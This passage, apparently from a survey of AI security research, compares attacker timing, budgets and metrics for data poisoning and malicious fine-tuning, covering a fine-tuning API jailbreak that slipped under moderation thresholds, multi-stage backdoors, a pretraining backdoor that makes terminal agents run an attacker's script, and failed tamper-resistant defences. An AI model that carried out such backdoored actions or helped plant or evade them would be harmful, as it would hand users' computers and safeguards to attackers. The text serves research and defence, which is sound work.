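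Suppose the provider has time for one inspection of the bookshop's model, which can detect either triggers that are fixed phrases or triggers that are topics, but not both. If the saboteur has already planted a phrase and the provider knows this, the provider looks for phrases and the attack fails. If the provider must first announce which kind it will look for, the saboteur plants the other kind and succeeds.

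Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies it to an intruder in a computer network who sees where the defender has placed protection before going further. It also considers intruders who have only a probabilistic belief about the defences, or no information at all, and who therefore gain less from moving second.

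#### Poisoned photographs

An older dispute about poisoning shows how the order of moves can matter. Fawkes, a program downloaded more than 500,000 times, makes barely visible changes to photographs before their owners post them. The changes are meant to make any facial recognition system that trains on these pictures fail to recognise the owner in an unaltered photograph. In poisoning research, the owner is called the attacker and the company collecting faces the defender, although most people would sympathise with the owner.

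Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that the owner of a picture is bound to lose. The owner can't change the alterations to a picture after a company has copied it, while the company "acts second" and can choose its training method afterwards. The company can run the public alteration program on other faces and train a model to ignore the changes, or it can wait for newer models. Fawkes, an alteration tool released in July 2020, did not work against a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, failed against a system built on another model released the same month.

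Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect no arms race, because a new version of Fawkes cannot protect pictures that a company already holds. They add that the advantage shifts to the attacker when people try to fool a finished system, for example by changing their appearance in front of the camera. The system's owner has then committed to a defence, and the attacker can adapt to it.

#### Poisoned text and open weights

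Someone who poisons web text is in much the same position as the owner of the photographs, because the text has to survive filters and training methods that the developer may not have chosen yet. Graf and colleagues tested this by pretraining small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then giving them ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

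However, the defender's advantage is smaller with language models than with faces. A company that collects faces can check whether its system recognises people, but a developer who holds a poisoned dataset may not recognise the poison or know that anyone has attacked. The attack may also need to work for less time, since a saboteur may need only one widely used model for a few months, whereas a photograph has to protect its owner for decades. Even if the developer discovers the poison later, Graf and colleagues note that removing the effects of pretraining poison may require training a new model from scratch.

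Releasing a model's weights reverses the order, so the attacker moves last. Once the developer has published the model, it cannot revise the safeguards in copies that others hold. An attacker can study the weights, try different kinds of fine-tuning in private, and use whichever works. The attacker can also wait for better techniques, so the safeguards have to withstand methods invented after release. Developers can simulate the attack by maliciously fine-tuning their own model before release, but only with the techniques that exist by then.

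Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defending open weights. They also ask why people would attack their own model and why its developer should care. They answer that the attacker may want to blame the developer for the harmful output, which treats the developer as the main victim. Alignment researchers and government institutes worry mostly about people who want help hurting someone else. These people have a more obvious reason to remove the model's refusals, and they needn't care who gets the blame.

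With a fine-tuning API, the provider and the customer can each act more than once. The provider sets a filter, the customer designs a training file to get past it, and the provider can then test the finished model and withdraw it, as OpenAI did with some of the models that Bowen and colleagues trained. The provider can usually move last, but by then the customer may already have the answers they wanted.

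A buyer who inspects a model after the seller has committed has the advantage of moving second only if the seller could not predict the inspection. Merrill and zekem's vendor won because the inventors of the detector, Introspection Adapters, had already published it, so a vendor could prepare for it before delivery. A vendor can also count on the adapters being slow to replace, since each new one requires hundreds of specially trained models.

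Some sellers could also plan for what the buyer does next. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe backdoors that become active only when the buyer fine-tunes the model. A buyer who tests the model on delivery and then fine-tunes it to sell books would be testing it before the backdoor is active.

Order matters much less when there is no adversary, because the bookshop's 20,000 innocent conversations will not change in response to the provider's filter.

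### What an attacker can afford

Besides access and timing, a budget narrows the possible attacks to those someone might actually carry out. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) based the budget of their attacker, an API customer, on real services. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens, and Google accepted only 4 megabytes of training data at a time. They allowed their attacker at most 5,000 training examples and spent no more than $100 of API credit on attacking GPT-4o, enough for about 1,000 examples.

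They also assumed that the provider runs a moderation filter over the file and refuses to train if the filter flags more than 15% of the examples. OpenAI rejects files with too many violations but doesn't publish the threshold, so 15% is an estimate.

That ceiling rules out the crudest attack, because OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 90% of an openly harmful dataset. But the tool also flagged 9.8% of HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of helpful answers, so a provider that lowered the ceiling to 5% would turn away an honest customer who uploaded it. Kazdan and colleagues kept the flagged share of their own data at 10.2%, barely above HelpSteer's.

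Within these limits, they spent about $85 and raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o answered from 8.6% to 57%. OpenAI paid them a bug bounty for reporting the flaw. The attack needed no unusual access, and anyone with a credit card could have paid for it. The number of attempts may limit an attacker more than money does, because OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated suspicious activity.

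### Attackers at several training stages

Sanderson and colleagues make the bolder assumption that poison gets into more than one stage of the same model's training. They argue that testing one stage at a time, as researchers usually do, produces a "single-attacker illusion" in which each attack looks harmless alone although the combination is harmful.

The experiments used four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The supervised fine-tuning data had 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, planted a backdoor that made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training afterwards reduced that rate almost to zero. A tester who looked only at the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

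It was dormant, at least in the sense that a little more poisoned data could bring it back. The table gives results for the smallest model trained with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

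Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as two ways to allocate the same total of 1.5% poisoned data, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so their sum does not measure the attacker's effort. Half a per cent of the refusals is about 22 examples, which an attacker might find much easier or harder to place than the same number of preference pairs. The gain from splitting the poison was also modest, because poisoning the preference pairs alone was nearly enough.

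The combination mattered more when the developer trained a reward model first. Poisoning only the refusals or only the preference data (up to 5% of it) had almost no effect, but poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models, though not in the smallest. In a longer pipeline, a clean round of direct preference optimization between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the backdoor, and poisoning the later stage did not restore it.

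These strong results all come from one attacker who uses the same trigger at both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also tested separate attackers with different triggers and no knowledge of each other. They scored the answers with a clean reward model, which gave more harmful answers lower scores. With direct preference optimization, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the earlier attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the later attacker's. Using both triggers gave about the same result as using the later one alone. With a separate reward model, neither trigger had much effect.

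The 2026 result is therefore mainly a warning about coordination. An insider or a contractor who supplies both kinds of data could coordinate the poisoning, but two strangers who each poison a different stage would gain little from each other.

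## What counts as a successful attack or defence

Researchers combine the attack success rate with other measures, because a high rate doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Suppose a tester types the saboteur's phrase into the bookshop's chatbot 100 times, and it names the murderer in 60 of its replies. The attack success rate is 60%. But if the chatbot also names murderers when nobody types the phrase, the staff will notice within a day and replace it. If the poisoned data has ruined its ability to follow plots, it may name the wrong character, which wouldn't spoil the book. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

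| Measure | What it counts | Who mostly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Test cases in which the behaviour the attacker wants appears | Security |
| Clean accuracy | Cases without the trigger in which the model behaves normally | Security |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Cases with a similar but different cue in which the model behaves normally | Security |
| Harmfulness score | How fully a model answers harmful requests | Both |
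| Retained capability | Scores on ordinary tests, compared with those before the attack or defence | Both |
| Misaligned-answer rate | Harmful but coherent answers, usually to ordinary questions | Alignment |
| Added capability for harm | What a model lets someone do that other available tools do not | Developers deciding on a release, and policy researchers |

### Scoring backdoors, lost refusals and misalignment

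Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy measure how well an attacker has hidden a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor that switches a model from English to German, they also tried strings that resembled the trigger. If the bookshop's chatbot answered "hardback edition, please" in German too, its near-trigger accuracy would be poor, and an ordinary customer would be more likely to expose the attack.

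Malicious fine-tuning needs no trigger, so researchers measure how harmful the model has become and how much ability it has kept. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Its harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, so a wrong answer can still score highly. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that raised this score the most, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests it was probably much less able to help with the harmful requests it now accepted.

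They therefore counted an attack only if it lowered the test score by no more than a tenth. Even with this limit, every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. They reported both the worst result for each model and the average over the malicious attacks, which gives a rough idea of how long an attacker would have to search. Qwen3-4B scored 0.85 at worst and 0.76 on average, while the base version, which lacks the later training that makes it an assistant, scored 0.89 and 0.84. The best attack worked almost as well on the assistant as on the base version, but an attacker who picked a method at random would have done somewhat worse against the assistant.

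A defence needs the same check on capability. The defence TAR lowered a Llama model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask a second model to judge the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows a common rule in which the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, gibberish could be counted as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues also let the judge mark an answer as a refusal instead of scoring it, so that refusals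 count as neither aligned nor misaligned.

A low rate of misaligned answers means little without a comparison. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports a test of models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.9%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study found a lower rate, 4.0%, after training on deliberately bad code. The rate also depends on the denominator, since 54 is 4.5% of all 1,200 answers.

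Judges also make mistakes, and they may make more of them with some models than with others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

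Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks on the first model as successes, along with 30% of the failed ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

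The test questions can also be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of forbidden political activity, they thought complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one request in ten.

### Average loss and worst loss

Safety and security researchers also tend to optimise for different things. Let θ stand for a model together with its safeguards, and L(θ, x) for the loss, or harm, when the model receives input x. Safety researchers usually try to minimise the expected loss over D, the distribution of inputs in ordinary use:

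min over θ of E[ L(θ, x) ], with x drawn from D.

Security researchers try to minimise the greatest loss that an attacker can cause:

min over θ of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a) ].

Here A is the set of attacks the threat model permits, and L(θ, a) is the loss when the attacker uses attack a. This is the game in which the defender commits first. Qi and colleagues note that developers mostly train refusals with the first objective. Developers collect many harmful requests and lower the model's average chance of answering them. This helps with similar requests but guarantees nothing about a request that someone has deliberately made different.

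Suppose one input in a million triggers a fault in a chatbot. If each failure has a loss of 1, the expected loss per ordinary use is 0.000001. But the worst-case loss is 1, because an attacker who knows such an input can cause the failure every time. A tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the fault.

Lowering the failure rate for ordinary users may not improve the worst case. If retraining removes half the inputs that set off the fault, ordinary users will see about five failures instead of ten, but an attacker needs only one input that still works. The worst case also depends on the threat model. An attacker who has to guess the input would need about a million attempts on average, and a provider might well notice those.

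Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to connect the two objectives. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they give each query i a probability pᵢ of producing the harmful behaviour. The highest pᵢ among the queries is the worst-query risk. The share of queries with a pᵢ above some threshold is the behaviour frequency. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when people send n queries once each:

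1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the worst-query risk were one in a million and every query carried that same risk, the aggregate risk over ten million queries would be about 99.995%.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow fairly predictably as the number of queries rises, so a small test can help predict the risk in a large deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure and tries something new.

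### A backdoor that runs commands

The difference between one attempt and many matters a great deal for a recent result on poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent, here a model that types commands into a computer's terminal, run an attacker's program. They trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. The attacker controls only the poisoned text and doesn't know the model's design, how the developer will train it later or what format its conversations will have.

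The planted behaviour is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the command, so the same backdoor could copy files one month and delete them the next.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One is a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is any file path containing "anthropic", which would appear on Anthropic's own computers without the attacker putting it there. They also wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and replies with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

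All the later training used clean data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples. Terminal tasks made up half of the main part of this set, and some safe answers to harmful requests were added. Preference training on 9,369 pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks followed. The table shows the results after all these stages for models poisoned with prose, averaged over three training runs.

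| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean training had almost no effect on the strongest backdoor. Its figure in the third column was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. The sample conversations reached only 3.2% with the same trigger and model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit, which later conversations overwrite, while the prose teaches something more like a belief, which nothing in the clean data corrects.

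The backdoor also did well on the other measures. After the clean training, the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary terminal requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts at the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with a trigger. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, so a capability test would have raised no suspicion.

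For the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned models ran the command when a setup request had another company's name in the path. That test would show whether the models had learned to react to "anthropic" or to setup requests more generally. The test prompts for this trigger were setup requests, and the paper's example asks the agent to use a "remote setup script", which already suggests a download. Hu and colleagues rejected such tasks for the rare string because they might set off the behaviour by themselves. This difference in prompts may also explain part of the gap between the two triggers.

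The attack needed many poisoned documents. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The command never appeared in five runs with 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. These smaller amounts had only one training run each. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested nothing above 4 billion parameters.

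### One success in 32 attempts

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the model each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contained the command, a measure they call Pass@32. On its own, Pass@32 is a poor guide to the chance that any particular run goes wrong.

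If pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at prompt i succeeds, the expected Pass@32 is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)³²

over all the prompts. Suppose every prompt has the same chance, p. Solving 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927 gives p ≈ 0.079, so a model that ran the command in only 7.9% of attempts would reach the headline figure. Now suppose that 92.7% of the prompts succeed every time and the rest never do. Pass@32 is the same, but the average success rate for a single attempt is now 92.7%.

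For any other mixture of prompts, the single-attempt rate falls between these limits. It cannot be above 92.7%, because 32 attempts succeed at least as often as one. The lower limit holds because Pass@32 rises steeply and then flattens as a prompt's chance of success on a single attempt increases. For a given average chance, Pass@32 is therefore highest when all prompts have the same chance, so equal chances reach 92.7% with the smallest average.

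The measured rate, given in the paper's appendix, is 50.9%. It varied from 37.2% to 61.8% between training runs, while Pass@32 varied only from 87.9% to 96.7%. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Roughly 7% did not, so the model must have been very unlikely to run the command for some prompts.

The choice of measure also changes how fast the danger seems to grow with model size. Between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 less than doubles, but the single-attempt rate rises almost fivefold. At 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 is already so close to 100% that it can hardly rise further.

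Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a company whose agents handle such file paths all day and run commands without approval. Pass@32 only approximates this situation, though, because it repeats the same request 32 times, while a company's requests would vary. The single-attempt rate better shows an engineer what will probably happen on the next task. It is also more useful if a person or a monitoring program checks each command, because the first bad command might expose the backdoor before there are 31 more attempts.

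A comparison between attacks has to count success the same way for each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new jailbreak appeared to beat an older one by 89% to 31%. The new method got 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the older method got one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a small Llama 2 model plain harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once without any jailbreak. Their paper covers attacks through prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors.

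### What an attacker can do that they couldn't do before

Attack success rates don't show whether an attacker gains anything useful. OpenAI had to consider this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked its own model. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

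They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

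OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the tests. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both.

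The second question is about added capability. If C(m) measures how much harm someone could do with model m, and B is the set of tools they could use anyway, then a new model m′ adds

C(m′) − max over b in B of C(b).

In practice, Wallace and colleagues had to use test scores in place of C. On their own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored lower than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on all but one, where it led by one point. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning.

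The hacking results were weaker. Training improved the model's scores on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints it solved none of the exercises that imitate an attack on a whole network. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

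The result depends heavily on what belongs in B, and the study's choices may bias it in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals that was not publicly available. They treat it as an upper limit on what someone might extract from the public version with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent parts. If that limit is higher than attackers could actually reach, the comparison with o3 understates what gpt-oss added.

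Comparing a new model with existing ones also has a weakness that better tests would not fix. Suppose ten developers release open models, each 3 points more dangerous than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the total rises by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, as OpenAI's first question does.

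*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, partly because other people will keep fine-tuning the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month.

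### The same result, judged differently

The attack on gpt-oss was a complete success by the usual security standard, because afterwards the model refused almost none of the requests it was supposed to refuse. It was a minor risk by the standard of added capability, because the unrestricted model could do little in biology or hacking that other models could not. Both verdicts can be correct, since the two research groups' results don't contradict each other.

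A low success rate can also hide a serious risk. The rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model worked in only 1.8% of attempts, but if an agent encountered the string and ran the command even once, a stranger could take control of the user's computer.

Every defence may fail a strict worst-case test, so the test may not help compare them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious. A safeguard that falls after ten minutes of training and one that takes a skilled team a month to remove would both fail the strict test. A developer choosing between them would also want to know what resources an attacker needs to remove each one.

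## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

A developer can find out how hard a safeguard is to remove only if someone seriously tries to remove it. Security researchers have long held that such tests should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the system fell into enemy hands. In AI, the rule means that a defence counts as tested only after someone has studied it and tried to defeat it with an attack designed for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

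Suppose the bookshop's provider rejects any upload that contains the word "murderer". The filter might do well when tested on last year's malicious uploads, but a saboteur who knew the rule would write "the killer" instead.

### Nine defences for image classifiers

AI researchers take the rule seriously in large part because of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker usually finds these changes using the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

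Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference whose designers had claimed they would hold against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but an attacker could no longer use the gradient to find them, for example because the defence added random noise or a processing step that has no gradient.

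Athalye and colleagues wrote attacks that estimated the gradient in other ways. They stayed within each paper's threat model and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the seven defences classified none of the attacked images correctly.

All nine papers argued that their defences could withstand adaptive attacks, but the defences' designers had not found the attacks that worked.

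The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the classifier's loss, and δ is a change that alters no pixel by more than a set amount. The stronger of the two defences still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, consistent with its designers' claims. It was far from secure, but six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients did much worse, classifying 9% or less correctly. The seventh classified 55% correctly, but on a much easier set of images.

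Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Other researchers began to treat defences that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the checklist, like a fixed list of attacks, doesn't cover every case and so can't establish that a defence is sound.

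### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Ordinary refusals do not survive malicious fine-tuning, so researchers have tried to build open-weight models that resist it, even though the attacker moves last.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea of adversarial training. In each round of their method, TAR, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps, a step being one update of the parameters. The developer then adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

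min over θ of λ₁ E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ L_retain(θ),

where θ is the model, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the harmful ability. L_retain protects ordinary abilities by penalising poor predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's internal activations on it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

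The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Maximising the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word in text on dangerous subjects worked better.

The tests of TAR used multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while every rival defence ended above 60%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, which the revised version reduced to hundreds.

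RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, is an attempt to remove harmful information from the model's internal representations. Its loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

The first part is the usual loss on harmless examples. The second measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the harmful text, so fine-tuning could make little use of them. The third part is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at producing them.

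Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 10,000 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score to between 0.72 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the RepNoise defence, the score stayed at 0.12 or 0.13, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. They acknowledged that higher learning rates, more data or harmful questions from a different collection could still defeat the defence.

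Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the training ruin it. The loss is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β cos(g_a, g_b).

L_ul falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful answers, and L_up falls as it gets better at refusing. The vectors g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless examples, and the cosine between them is −1 when they point in opposite directions. A small step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηg_a, which, to a first approximation, changes the loss on harmless tasks by −η g_a·g_b. If the gradients oppose each other, g_a·g_b is negative, so each step of the attack damages the model by raising its loss on harmless tasks.

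Wang and colleagues describe the result as a "no-win situation" for the attacker, because a mild attack leaves the model harmless and a strong one makes it useless. However, they built and attacked the defence using different examples from the same collection of harmful questions, which probably favours the defence.

### The same attacks, repeated

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image defences, also helped re-test TAR and RepNoise. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) stayed within the threat models that the defences' designers had set.

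They began by repeating the original test of RepNoise with the designers' own model, code and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, so that they could run each attack five times with different results. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as Llama 2 without the defence. Three attacks on TAR that had failed or only partly worked in the original paper each raised the score on biosecurity questions above 60% in the best of five runs. An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the most harmful model, so a defence that usually works offers little protection.

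TAR's designers had found that their defence largely failed against LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. But only two of their original 28 biosecurity attacks used LoRA, so this failure had little effect on the average they reported. Twenty of the 28 used the same dataset with different settings. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that TAR's designers should have given the worst result more prominence.

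They also looked at why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few updates were so large that they seem to have broken the model before it could learn anything. Once the researchers made the training more stable, the attack worked reliably. This resembles the case of the image classifiers, where the weakness remained and the defence had only disrupted the usual method of finding it.

Both defences were supposed to remove dangerous information, which training on unrelated data could not then bring back. Yet RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that it could withstand attacks of this kind. With TAR, the model's biosecurity score recovered after training on text the designers had chosen as material the model was meant to retain. A customer like the bookshop could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

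The re-test also showed that TAR had side effects. It cut the Llama model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8% and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%, because the model's answers were often nonsense. The model also sometimes gave nonsense answers to "What is microbiology?" The share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its original refusals.

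These figures are for a corrected version of TAR. The earlier version scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the same questions were in the model's usual chat format. The correction fixed that problem, but the new model was much worse at harmless biology.

### The same attack for longer

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the attacker keeps training. They classified fifteen defences by how the developer represents a future attacker in the loss function. The last column of the table shows why each kind of protection may stop working.

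| What the developer plans for | Examples | Why protection may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A small change to the model's parameters or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Long training can change the model more |
| Fine-tuning that builds on existing harmful representations | RepNoise | Long training can rebuild the representations |
| A short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | A real attack can last longer |
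| Harmful training that damages harmless abilities | SEAM, SDD | Nothing maintains the link after release |

They then applied six of the fifteen defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, which made 72 runs. The six did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. They were following older advice about image classifiers to check that doubling the length of an attack does not make it more successful.

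All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than at release. Their harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. The defences made little difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. With Vaccine on Llama 2, the score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's general ability improved.

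VAA on a model called Zephyr was the main exception, and its harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But this version of Zephyr was much less able before the attack, scoring 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. In some other runs, the attack reduced the model's general ability. VAA on Qwen3 ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its general ability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255, so it might be of little use to someone who wanted competent help with a crime.

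Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one dataset, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. They did not design attacks for particular defences, because they wanted to be sure that extra training alone caused any failure. An adaptive attacker could presumably do at least as well, so these results are a lower limit on how badly the defences would fail.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

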